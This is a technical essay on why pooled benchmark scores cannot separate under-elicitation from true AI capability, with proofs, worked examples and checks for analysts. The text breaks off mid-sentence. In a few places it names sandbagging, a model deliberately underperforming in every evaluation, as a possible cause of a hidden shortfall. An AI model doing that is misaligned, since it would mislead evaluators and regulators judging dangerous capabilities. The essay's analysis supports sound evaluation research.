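# Why evaluation scores cannot separate under-elicitation from true AI capability, and what can still be concluded

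## What a pooled capability estimate is and where elicitation enters

A pooled capability estimate is a single figure for how capable an AI model is that analysts infer from several evaluations together. The evaluations may be different benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), runs by different organisations, or a mixture. Analysts use these estimates to compare models, to track progress over years as individual benchmarks are introduced and retired, and to judge whether a model is capable enough that its developer or a government should act. Each evaluation provides a record of how often the model succeeded at tasks under a particular set-up.

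Suppose two models each solve 50 out of 100 tasks in every evaluation anyone runs. One is weak, and no better prompt, tool or budget would raise its score. The other could solve 75, but its evaluators all gave it poor tools and cut it off too early. Their scores are identical, so any method that uses only scores must give both models the same capability estimate. More evaluations run in the same way would not distinguish the models, because both would get the same results again.

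### Capability needs a class of methods

The weak and the strong model differ in *elicitation*, which is everything evaluators do to draw performance out of a trained model: prompts, tools, token budgets (limits on how much text the model may process and produce), fine-tuning, and scaffolds. A scaffold is software that keeps track of the task, gives the language model access to tools, and turns its text into actions. These choices can change scores considerably. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

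Neither number is *the* capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The higher one came from a more laborious set-up, and another team with more time might have scored higher still. *Capability*, written C, here means how well a model would do, on a numerical scale, under the best elicitation within a stated class of methods and budgets. One class might include all prompts and all public scaffolds up to a million tokens per task. Another might add fine-tuning and six months of engineering. The same model then has two values of C, both correct, and a dispute about which is its "true capability" is a dispute about which class matters for the decision at hand. The class needs a limit on fine-tuning, because otherwise it would include training the model from scratch, and C would describe the trainer's resources more than the model.

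The *elicitation shortfall*, b, is a model's capability, C, minus the level it reaches in one evaluation. Apart from sampling noise, b is zero or positive if the stated class of elicitation methods includes whatever the evaluators did. If C is defined by prompting alone, fine-tuning can easily raise the model's level above C, which makes b negative.

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues more generally that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a plain measurement, and that anyone who reads capability from it has adopted a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Most published evaluations rest on classical test theory, from psychometrics, in which an observed score equals a true score plus an error that averages zero. Item response theory instead assumes an underlying ability and gives each question its own difficulty. The two theories can disagree about the same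 answers. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, a small Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one, because its questions were easier.

Their objection to the error term matters most here. They argue that AI systems' deviations from the true score are often systematic. They write the observed score as the true score plus separate shifts for the wording of the question, for settings such as sampling temperature, and for context such as the system prompt, plus random noise. To recover ability from scores under varied wording, they have to assume that the wording shifts average zero over natural rephrasings, and they state that ability cannot be determined from the data without this assumption. The assumption is debatable for wording and necessarily false for elicitation as defined above, because a shortfall can only lower the score and so cannot average zero unless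 it is zero everywhere.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior and the logit scale

Nobody observes C directly. Statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable*, and they estimate it by writing down how it would generate the data they observe.

Suppose an analyst thinks that a model's success rate is either 50% or 75%, and the model then solves three tasks out of four. That result has probability 0.25 if the rate is 50% and 0.42 if it is 75%. These numbers are the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each candidate rate. The *prior* is the probability the analyst gave each candidate before seeing the data. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the *posterior*. With a prior of one half on each candidate, the posterior probability of the 75% rate is 0.63. An analyst who began with only 0.2 on that rate would end at 0.30. If the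 model solved 300 tasks out of 400, the likelihoods would differ so much that the two analysts would reach nearly the same posterior.

The analysts agree only because the candidates give the data different probabilities. If two candidates give every possible set of scores the same probability, the likelihood cancels out and each analyst keeps their original odds between them.

Percentages are awkward for this work because they stop at 0 and 100, so analysts often use the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A success rate of 50% has logit 0, 80% has logit 1.39, and 20% has logit −1.39. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts a logit back into a success rate. Adding one logit raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, which matches the common experience that the last few points on a benchmark come slowly.

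### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known pooled estimate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put models and benchmarks on one scale with a single equation:

score of model m on benchmark k = σ(αₖ(Cₘ − Dₖ))

Here Cₘ is the estimated capability of the model, Dₖ the difficulty of the benchmark and αₖ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

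Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to link them. If two models share one benchmark and each shares others with further models, the fit can place all of them on the same scale. That scale has no natural zero or unit, because predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. The analyst therefore has to supply an *anchor*, a value fixed by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to zero and its slope to one.

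Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself, with consistent set-ups, and collected the remaining scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for different models on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and how much computation a model may spend on its answer, but their equation has no term for any of these. The fitted Cₘ therefore summarizes the levels a model showed under whatever elicitation it happened to receive, and it equals capability as defined above only if the shortfalls are zero.

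The current index, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, keeps the equation but fits it with Bayesian methods. Capability and difficulty have wide, flat priors. The likelihood allows each score to vary around its predicted value by an amount estimated separately for each benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130, and GPT-5, set at 150, anchor the scale. Every other model gets a posterior distribution, which Epoch AI reports as a mean and a 90% credible interval, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, for instance, OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.67, with an interval from 140.92 to 143.72. That interval reflects noise in the scores and uncertainty about difficulties and slopes, but not uncertainty about whether the evaluators of o1 elicited its best performance, because the equation still has no elicitation term.

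Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute values on the index are meaningful only in comparison with one another. It also says that scores can mislead when developers publish only their best results or optimise for particular benchmarks. Both would make a model look too capable. Under-elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more serious mistake when a decision concerns dangerous capabilities.

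### What hierarchical pooling adds

Agentic evaluations, in which a model works through many steps with tools, often cost hundreds of dollars in tokens per task, according to the announcement of *HiBayES* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators therefore end up with few observations per task and uneven numbers of observations across domains. The institute addresses this with a framework, set out in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), that treats the data as nested: repeated attempts within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains.

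In a hierarchical model of this kind, each domain has its own success rate on the logit scale, drawn from a common distribution whose centre and spread the model also estimates. The result is *partial pooling*, in which the estimate for a domain with little data moves towards the common centre, while the estimate for a domain with plenty of data stays close to that domain's own average. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues used 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the posterior means were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Combining all the answers would give an overall figure of about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to reflect the gap between them.

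Pooling improves both effect estimates and model rankings. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of attaching uncertainty to evaluation results and found hierarchical models the most stable on an agentic benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of observations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 means the ranking would repeat perfectly.

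Partial pooling compares evaluations with one another, though, so it can detect and correct for one that is lower than the rest. If all of them understate the model's capability by the same amount, the estimated common centre will be too low by that amount, and the agreement among the evaluations will narrow the interval around it. Hardy and colleagues make the related point that hierarchical priors will produce an estimate for a comparison that the data barely support, but cannot supply the missing evidence.

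### Writing the shortfall into the equation

To reason about this, the shortfall has to appear in the model. For one AI model and a set of evaluations numbered by e, the equation becomes

expected score in evaluation e = σ(αₑ(C − bₑ − Dₑ)), with bₑ = B + uₑ

B is the *shared shortfall*, the part common to all the evaluations in the pool. It might come from a scaffolding technique not yet invented, a low token budget that every team chose, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The term uₑ is specific to one evaluation and reflects, for example, a team's unusually good scaffold or strict time limit. By convention, the uₑ average zero over evaluations of the kind in the pool, so B is the average shortfall. A single uₑ can be negative, but the total shortfall bₑ cannot.

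Earlier work has used additive terms of this kind. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) modelled success on coding tasks as σ(ability of the language model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task). They tested the fit by predicting held-out results for pairs of model and scaffold that it had seen only separately. Luettgau and colleagues note that their framework can also estimate the effects of scaffolds and other test conditions explicitly. Simple addition is an approximation, because some models may gain more from a given scaffold than others do. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this interaction in their analysis of 22 agent benchmarks and found that it mattered. They could rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but the underlying models with only 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited further tasks of the same kind would have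 raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10. In the notation above, uₑ includes the interactions that differ between evaluations, and B includes the rest.

All of these studies estimate differences between scaffolds that appear in their data. A coefficient for "scaffold" therefore does not measure how much better the best scaffold in the stated class might perform than the best one in the data.

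Scores can sometimes separate a distortion from an ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) studied 68 agents that had to find rewards in a simulated arena, and estimated each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, preference for left or right, and noise level. The 69 tasks placed rewards on both sides, which made it possible to distinguish a preference for the left from poor navigation, because an agent with the preference fails mostly on one side while a poor navigator fails on both. B is by definition the part that does not vary across the pooled evaluations, so they provide no similar contrast for separating it from ability.

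Epoch AI's figures imply that a model with a capability of 150 and a shared shortfall, B, of ten index points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, the same scores as a fully elicited model with a capability of 140. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. The next section proves that B is not identified. A Bayesian analyst who includes B in the model must still give it a prior, here called the *bias prior*, and the estimates of capability and B will depend on that prior because the scores cannot separate the two.

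### Four evaluators and one threshold

The calculations in later sections all use one small invented data set, in which four evaluators test the same model. Each evaluator chooses its own prompts, scaffold and token budget, and runs the model on 400 tasks with difficulty 0 and slope 1, so the logit of the expected success rate is C − bₑ.

| Evaluator | Tasks solved | Success rate | Logit | Sampling error (logits) |
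|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 of 400 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 192 of 400 | 48% | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 208 of 400 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 220 of 400 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The mean of the four logits is 0, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%. The sampling error is the standard error for independent tasks, 1/√(np(1 − p)), or about 0.10 for n = 400 tasks and a success rate p near one half. This estimate is probably too low. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this formula predicts, especially in agentic settings.

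A decision depends on whether the model can succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks like these, under a class of elicitation methods that the decision-maker has named. That threshold is 1.39 on the logit scale.

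## Working out which quantities the scores determine

The four evaluators recorded success rates between 45% and 55%, and the decision depends on whether the model could reach 80% with better elicitation. The equation that links scores to capability determines how much such results can contribute to the decision, whatever the scores are.

### The proof for one shared shortfall

In the simplest case, every evaluation underestimates a model's capability by the same amount, B. The proof then takes five steps.

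1. On a task of difficulty D and slope α, the logit of the model's success rate is α(C − B − D).
2. Choose any number t, and replace C by C + t and B by B + t. If t is positive, the new pair describes a more capable model that its evaluators elicited less well.
3. The logit becomes α((C + t) − (B + t) − D). The two t's cancel, so the model has the same probability of success on every task as before.
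4. The probability of a complete set of results depends on C and B only through these success probabilities. Any set of results is therefore exactly as probable under the new pair as under the old one.
5. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 1, and it stays at 1 however many results of the same kind arrive.

The scores therefore do not determine C and B separately, but they do determine the difference C − B. This is the level the model showed, called L in the formulas below. In the four-evaluator example, L is about 0, which fits both a model with a capability of 0 and no shortfall and a model with a capability of 1.5 and a shortfall of 1.5. Only the second model would pass the 80% threshold.

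More data do settle questions about L. If the true level is 0 and an analyst compares it with a level of 0.1, each task adds on average about 0.00125 to the log-likelihood ratio. After 1,600 tasks, the typical odds in favour of the true level are about 7 to 1, and after 16,000 they are hundreds of millions to one. But each task adds exactly zero when the analyst compares (C = 0, B = 0) with (C = 1.5, B = 1.5).

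The argument holds for any model in which C and B appear only as a difference, whether or not it uses a sigmoid. It would fail if a shortfall affected the results in some other way, for instance by lowering scores on hard tasks more than on easy ones. An analyst who wants to use such an effect has to assume what form it takes. The rule that shortfalls cannot be negative restricts t in one direction only, because it keeps B from falling below zero but the scores set no upper limit on B.

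### Why an anchor leaves the problem in place

Ho and colleagues use the benchmark WinoGrande as an anchor. This removes the two free transformations of their own equation, which are a rescaling and a shift of all capabilities and difficulties together, but not the free transformation that B adds.

If every model in the pool has the same shortfall, the equation becomes σ(αₖ(Cₘ − B − Dₖ)). An analyst can then add any constant t to every capability and to B without changing the difficulties or any predicted score. WinoGrande still has difficulty 0 and slope 1. This shift is a third free transformation, and the anchor supplies only two constraints.

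Anchoring models instead of a benchmark does not help either. The current Epoch Capabilities Index fixes the values of two models, so we can no longer add t to every capability. But we can still add t to B and subtract t from every difficulty, which leaves C − B − D unchanged. GPT-5's value is set at 150 by convention, regardless of how much of its capability the evaluators failed to elicit.

Setting B to zero assumes that the evaluators got as much out of the model as anyone could within the stated class of methods. This is a factual claim that may be false, and adopting it as a third convention would not make it true. The zero point of a difficulty scale is different because it corresponds to nothing in the world, so an analyst can put it anywhere without making a mistake.

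### Several evaluators with different shortfalls

Evaluators rarely fall short by equal amounts. If evaluator e falls short by bₑ = B + uₑ, the level e finds is Lₑ = C − B − uₑ. C and B cancel when we subtract one evaluator's level from another's, leaving L₁ − L₂ = u₂ − u₁. Given enough tasks, the scores therefore determine which evaluator elicited more and by how much. But C and B still appear only as the difference C − B, so adding t to both leaves every Lₑ unchanged, as before.

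Adding evaluators does not close the gap. If the uₑ average zero over the evaluators in the pool, E evaluators give E levels, but the equation has E + 1 free unknowns: C, B and all but one of the uₑ. A fifth evaluator would add a fifth level but also another unknown, its own uₑ.

The following combinations all reproduce the results of the four evaluators exactly.

| Shared shortfall B | Capability C | Shortfalls of evaluators 1 to 4 | Predicted success rates | Success rate at full capability |
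|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.12, 0 | 45%, 48%, 52%, 55% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00, 0.88, 0.72, 0.60 | 45%, 48%, 52%, 55% | 69% |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.70, 1.58, 1.42, 1.30 | 45%, 48%, 52%, 55% | 82% |

The differences between evaluators are the same in every row, so the data also determine their spread. The standard deviation of the four levels is 0.18 logits. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10, and subtracting its variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 0.14 for real differences between the evaluators.

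Most analysts would handle these data with a *random-effects model*, a hierarchical model with evaluators in place of domains. The usual version draws the evaluators' deviations from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the mean were −B instead, the levels would vary around C − B, and the data would determine that centre and the spread but not C and B separately. Fixing the mean at zero treats the centre as C, which assumes that B is zero. Analysts often make this assumption without noticing, because the software doesn't prompt for a value of B.

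This is harmless if the centre is read only as the average result that evaluators of this kind would get, but it matters when someone reads the centre as capability. A simple random-effects calculation for the four evaluators gives a centre of 0 with a 95% interval of about ±0.17, or success rates from 46% to 54%. A hundred evaluators with the same spread would narrow this to between 49% and 51%. Both intervals lie far below the 80% threshold, and both exclude the model in the bottom row of the table, which would pass that threshold. Reading the zero mean as capability also implies that evaluators 3 and 4 got more out of the model than its best possible performance.

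Mean-zero effects are standard in work on leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), for example, splits the scores of more than 4,000 models into one overall mean and effects of architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment type, all centred on zero. The convention suits a study of where the variation in scores comes from.

### Why agreement between evaluators does not show that B is small

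Close agreement among evaluators is equally probable whether B is small or large, so it is not evidence that they have found the model's true capability. In the equation, how closely they agree depends on the spread of the uₑ and on sampling error, and B affects neither. Ten teams that use the same public scaffold and token limit will get similar results whether they underestimate the model's capability by a tenth of a logit or by two logits.

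Disagreement among evaluators is more informative. Because no shortfall can be negative, evaluator 4's 55% shows that the others missed something and that, apart from sampling error, the average shortfall is at least 0.20. If all four evaluators had found 50%, their scores would neither prove a shortfall nor rule one out.

Close agreement between teams' scores can be evidence against some causes of a shortfall. If one team's software misread answers and another team stopped the model too early, their results would probably differ, so agreement makes large mistakes of this kind less likely. This inference assumes that mistakes vary in size from team to team. That is reasonable for software faults, but not for a scaffolding technique that nobody has invented yet or a model that deliberately underperforms in every test.

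### Which conclusions cancel the shortfall

Many conclusions can be drawn without knowing B. We can identify them by writing each model's capability as the level it showed plus its shortfall, C = L + B, and checking what remains of B in the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Written with levels and shortfalls | The levels alone give the right answer if |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 exceeds model 2 by some amount | C₁ − C₂ = (L₁ − L₂) + (B₁ − B₂) | both models have the same shortfall |
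| Capability grows at some yearly rate | change in C = change in L + change in B | the shortfall stays constant |
| The model is below a human level H | C − H = (L − H) + B | B is smaller than H − L |
| The model is below a threshold T | C − T = (L − T) + B | B is smaller than T − L |

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale, o3 at 2.51 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. If under-elicitation lowers all three scores by the same amount, their ranking and the differences between them do not change. A shared shortfall also cancels from the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", the measure they suggest for readers who find the raw scale hard to interpret. On that measure, o1-mini is about half a jump better than GPT-4.

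If the shortfalls differ, the order holds only while the difference is smaller than the gap between the models. If evaluators left 0.2 units more capability untapped in o3 than in GPT-5, o3 would be the more capable model. GPT-4 would overtake GPT-5 only if the difference exceeded 1.05 units, which is nearly two years of frontier progress by their estimate. The order of models released close together is much easier to overturn, because the ten best models in their estimates lie within about 0.2 units of one another.

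Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels a shared shortfall only on the scale on which the shortfall is additive. Two models with capabilities of 1 and 2 logits would succeed on 73% and 88% of tasks, a gap of 15 percentage points. A shared shortfall of 2 logits would lower these rates to 27% and 50%, widening the gap to 23 points, although the gap in logits would still be 1.

Among models that set a new record when they appeared, Ho and colleagues find that estimated capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If the scores understate true capability by a constant amount, true capability grows at the same rate. If evaluators improve and the shortfall shrinks by 0.1 units a year, that improvement accounts for 0.1 of the measured growth, so true capability grows by only 0.45 a year, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.57. If evaluators fall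 behind and the shortfall grows by 0.1 a year, true capability grows by 0.65.

Newer models could have smaller or larger shortfalls than older ones. Scaffolds have improved, which shrinks shortfalls. But where a model had results from several set-ups, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, and a model that evaluators have tested for years may have results from more set-ups than one released last month. That would give newer models the larger shortfalls.

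A shrinking shortfall also makes extrapolation risky, because the shortfall cannot fall below zero. If it began at 0.3 and fell by 0.1 a year, it would be gone after three years. The measured trend would then slow from 0.55 to 0.45 a year, even though capability was growing as fast as before. Ho and colleagues extrapolate over about three years and expect a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028. At 0.45 a year, capability would gain 1.35 units over the same period.

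Claims that progress has sped up need another condition. Ho and colleagues find a break in the trend in April 2024, with a rate of 0.352 before it and 0.689 after. The increase of 0.337 is correct if the shortfall changed at the same rate in both periods, but the ratio of the two rates can still be wrong. They treat an acceleration as detected when the rate at least doubles, and their ratio of 1.95 falls just short. If the shortfall had shrunk by 0.1 a year throughout, capability would have grown at 0.252 before the break and 0.589 after, a ratio of 2.34, which would count as a detection.

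**Human baselines and fixed thresholds.** Suppose people succeed on 60% of the tasks in the four-evaluator example, which is 0.41 on the logit scale. The model's level of 0 is lower, but the model is more capable than people if B exceeds 0.41. (If the people were tired or badly paid, their own shortfall enters the comparison with the opposite sign.) Likewise, the model's capability is above the 80% threshold if B exceeds 1.39. If a model's level is already above the threshold, we can conclude that its capability is too, because a shortfall can only put its capability further above.

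A less obvious external comparison is the conversion of scores into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues convert their scale with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), which they fitted to levels shown in tests, so it predicts the horizon a model would show in similar tests. Someone who wants the horizon under the best elicitation has to add the shortfall B to C before converting. If the formula holds there too, a shortfall of 0.2 units means the true horizon is about twice as long as the one predicted from C alone.

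### When a shared shortfall starts to matter

Two analysts who disagree about B can assign the same probabilities to every future score from the pool. In the four-evaluator example, one analyst might believe that B is 0 and the other that it is 1.5. Both would expect a fifth evaluator of the same kind to find a success rate near 50%, with the same spread around it.

The two analysts disagree about conditions outside the pool. Suppose a well-funded company spends six months building the best scaffold it can for this model. The first analyst expects the model to reach 50%, and the second expects 82%. Questions about human baselines, danger thresholds and real deployments also fall outside the pool unless the elicitation they involve resembles the pool's. A threshold defined as "80% under the evaluators' usual set-up" would fall inside the pool, so B would be irrelevant to it.

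Analysts partly choose what the pool includes. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised agent scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified because a model with a scaffold built for one benchmark is rarely tested on others, so its estimate might be unrepresentative. This makes the models easier to compare but excludes some of the strongest elicitation available, so the estimates are less informative about what a determined user could get from a model.

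### What an analysis of scaffolds can and cannot recover

Hardy and colleagues' study of agent leaderboards is the most thorough attempt so far to separate models from the conditions of their evaluation. It uses 30,859 rollouts, each a single attempt at a task by a model and scaffold. Most come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by Princeton University researchers, and the rest come from thirteen benchmarks in a smaller collection, the Harbor Index.

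The Princeton data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark each. But nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and one general-purpose scaffold appears on eight, which links the results across benchmarks.

Their statistical model writes the logit of success as an overall mean plus separate effects for the benchmark, task, model and scaffold, and for combinations of these. From the spread of each effect they calculate *reliability*, the share of the variance in measured standing that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models tested on one benchmark with a given number of scaffolds and unlimited tasks, it is

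reliability = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds)

The second term in the denominator is there because some models benefit more than others from a particular scaffold. Adding tasks measures this advantage more precisely, but only adding scaffolds averages it out.

On the nine Princeton benchmarks, reliability is high for fixed pairs of model and scaffold and much lower for models alone. The gap arises because a good scaffold counts towards a pair's performance but is a source of error in ranking models. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain, on a test of airline customer service, would be from 0.572 to 0.669.

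The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. They are imprecise because there are so few scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577. They are still good reason to doubt that shortfalls are equal across models, as comparisons between models require.

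Across the leaderboard, scaffold effects have a standard deviation of 0.79 logits, about the same as the 0.78 for models. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% success rate to 69%. But both sets of effects have a mean of zero by assumption, so the analysis cannot measure a shortfall common to all scaffolds. If all thirteen scaffolds lacked a technique worth one logit, the loss would lower only the overall mean, which Hardy and colleagues estimate at −1.95. Without the loss, the mean would be −0.95, and every ranking, variance and reliability figure would be the same.

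A short proof in their appendix shows where it drops out. They take a simplified statistical model, in which each predicted result is the sum of an overall mean, a model effect and a scaffold effect, and ask whether two different sets of effects could predict the same results. If so, any change in a model's effect must be offset by an opposite change in the effect of each scaffold that the model used. Because pairs share models and scaffolds, in a fully linked data set all model effects must shift by one constant and all scaffold effects by the same constant in the opposite direction. This is the same as the shift by t, with capability going up and elicitation going down. Hardy and colleagues rule it out by centring the effects, which fixes the constant by convention. This is harmless for their purpose, since they want to compare models with one another.

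Their test for more complicated models gives the same result. Two sources of variation can be separated only if some pairs of observations share one source but not the other. For example, separating a model's general ability from its aptitude for a particular benchmark requires that some models appear on several benchmarks. Separating C from B would require two evaluations of the same model that share its capability but not the shortfall B. The pool contains no such pair, because B is defined as the shortfall common to all its evaluations.

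Hierarchical priors do not solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues warn that such priors cannot replace missing evidence, referring to "disconnected components", which are groups of results that share no models or scaffolds with each other. Untried elicitation methods are a more extreme case because they have no results at all, so partial pooling across existing scaffolds cannot show how a model would perform with them.

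They also calculate a stricter kind of reliability for absolute scores, which counts as error anything that moves all models up or down together, such as an unusually hard set of tasks or an unusually weak scaffold. It is lower than the reliability of rankings on all nine benchmarks and stays near zero on several of them even with more tasks. They conclude that these benchmarks do not support reliable absolute scores, which a fixed threshold requires. This measure covers only differences among the kinds of scaffold that evaluators already use, so it would be very high for a set of scaffolds that all fell short of the models' true capability by the same two logits.

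### Checks an analyst can run

In a large model with many benchmarks, slopes and evaluator effects, it can be hard to see by inspection which quantities the data determine. Three checks help, but only if the model includes B. A model without B will pass all of them because it cannot represent the problem.

**Count the directions without information.** The *Fisher information matrix* describes how sharply the likelihood is expected to fall as the parameters move away from their true values. Where it is flat in some direction, the data contain no information about movement in that direction. For C and B, with 1,600 tasks at a success rate near 50%, difficulty 0 and slope 1, the matrix is

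| | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 400 | −400 |
| **B** | −400 | 400 |

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it is not flat. Here the second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the rank is 1, although there are two parameters. The flat direction is the one in which C and B rise by equal amounts. Using ten times as many tasks would multiply every entry by ten but leave the rank at 1. When the four evaluators have separate shortfalls, there are five free parameters and the rank is 4.

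Software calculates the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature along its main directions, and the analyst counts those that are zero apart from rounding error. For Ho and colleagues' equation, with enough overlap between models and benchmarks, there should be two zeros without an anchor and none with one. Adding B should bring back one zero. A different number points to a mistake in the code or to a group of models that shares no benchmarks with the others. Repeating the calculation at several parameter values is worthwhile because the matrix describes the likelihood only near the point where it is evaluated.

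The analyst has to calculate the matrix from the likelihood alone, because a prior adds curvature and can make an uninformative direction look informative. Hardy and colleagues warn that a proper posterior (one whose probabilities sum to one) is not in itself evidence that the data identify a quantity. Penalties on large parameter values have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues use one to stabilise their fit. If an analyst added a non-negative B to their equation and penalised it in the same way, the software would return a single best value for B. That value would be zero for a pool of models with positive levels, because any larger B would raise the penalty without improving the fit.

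The analyst picks two sets of parameters that differ only in the suspect direction, such as (C = 0.2, B = 0.2) and (C = 1.5, B = 1.5), simulates results from each, and fits the same model to both. If the two fits give the same estimate of C apart from sampling noise, the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on a model that infers eight cognitive capabilities from an AI system's answers to 19,535 test items. In their model, success on an item depends on how far the capabilities exceed the item's demands, plus an intercept. They point out that raising every capability and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves all predictions unchanged. A separate intercept for each AI system thus has the same effect as a separate elicitation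 shortfall.

In a simulation of 20 systems with known capabilities, a model fit with a separate intercept for each system recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. It hardly recovered overall levels, for which the correlation was 0.12. When all the systems shared one intercept, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98.

The improvement depends on an assumption that was true by construction, because the simulated systems did share an intercept. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that simulating and fitting with the same model shows only that the method is consistent with itself. A correlation across systems also cannot reveal an error common to all of them. If every estimated level had been too low by one unit, the correlation would still have been 0.98. Anyone who uses simulation to look for a shared shortfall should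 therefore report the average signed error and include cases in which the shortfall is large.

**Refitting with more data** can show whether the data determine a quantity. If they do, four times as many observations roughly halve its interval. The table shows the uncertainty about L and C for one evaluator and a success rate of 50%. The calculation uses a flat prior on C and a normal prior on B with a standard deviation of 1, and for simplicity it ignores the rule that B cannot be negative.

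| Tasks | Standard deviation of L | Standard deviation of C |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 1.001 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

The uncertainty about L halves at each step, while the uncertainty about C levels off at 1, the standard deviation that the analyst assigned to B in advance.

An interval can also stop shrinking because the analyst has added the wrong kind of data. With four evaluators whose shortfalls have a standard deviation of 0.14, unlimited tasks would still leave an error of about 0.07 in the average level, because all the extra results would come from the same four set-ups. With 400 such evaluators, the error would fall to 0.007. The analyst should therefore enlarge a simulated data set by adding evaluators and benchmarks as well as tasks. The error in the average level keeps falling as evaluators are added, while the standard deviation of C remains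 at 1.

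## Computing how far the posterior depends on the bias prior

In the table at the end of the previous section, the uncertainty about C stopped falling at 1, the standard deviation the analyst had assigned to B. A Bayesian estimate of capability thus combines information from the scores and the bias prior, and in this model we can calculate exactly how much comes from each.

### Separating what the scores inform from what they do not

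Analysts naturally think in terms of C and B, because they can have opinions about how capable a model is and how well evaluators elicited that capability. But the likelihood depends only on the level L = C − B, so the calculation is simpler if we describe each possibility by L and B instead. This loses no information, since C = L + B.

Paul Gustafson calls such a description a *transparent parameterization* in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (2011). It divides the unknowns into a part that enough data would reveal and a part that does not affect the data once the first part is fixed. Here L is the first part and B is the second.

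Any prior on L and B can be written as p(L) × p(B | L), the prior for the level times the prior for the shortfall at that level. The scores have probability p(scores | L), which does not involve B. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives

p(L, B | scores) = p(L | scores) × p(B | L)

The scores appear only in the first factor, so the posterior of B given L equals the prior of B given L, whatever the scores are.

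As results accumulate, the first factor narrows to a single point, the true level L₀. The distribution that remains is the *limiting posterior*: B follows its prior given L₀, and C is L₀ + B. If the analyst's priors on C and B are independent, the limiting posterior density of C at a value c is proportional to

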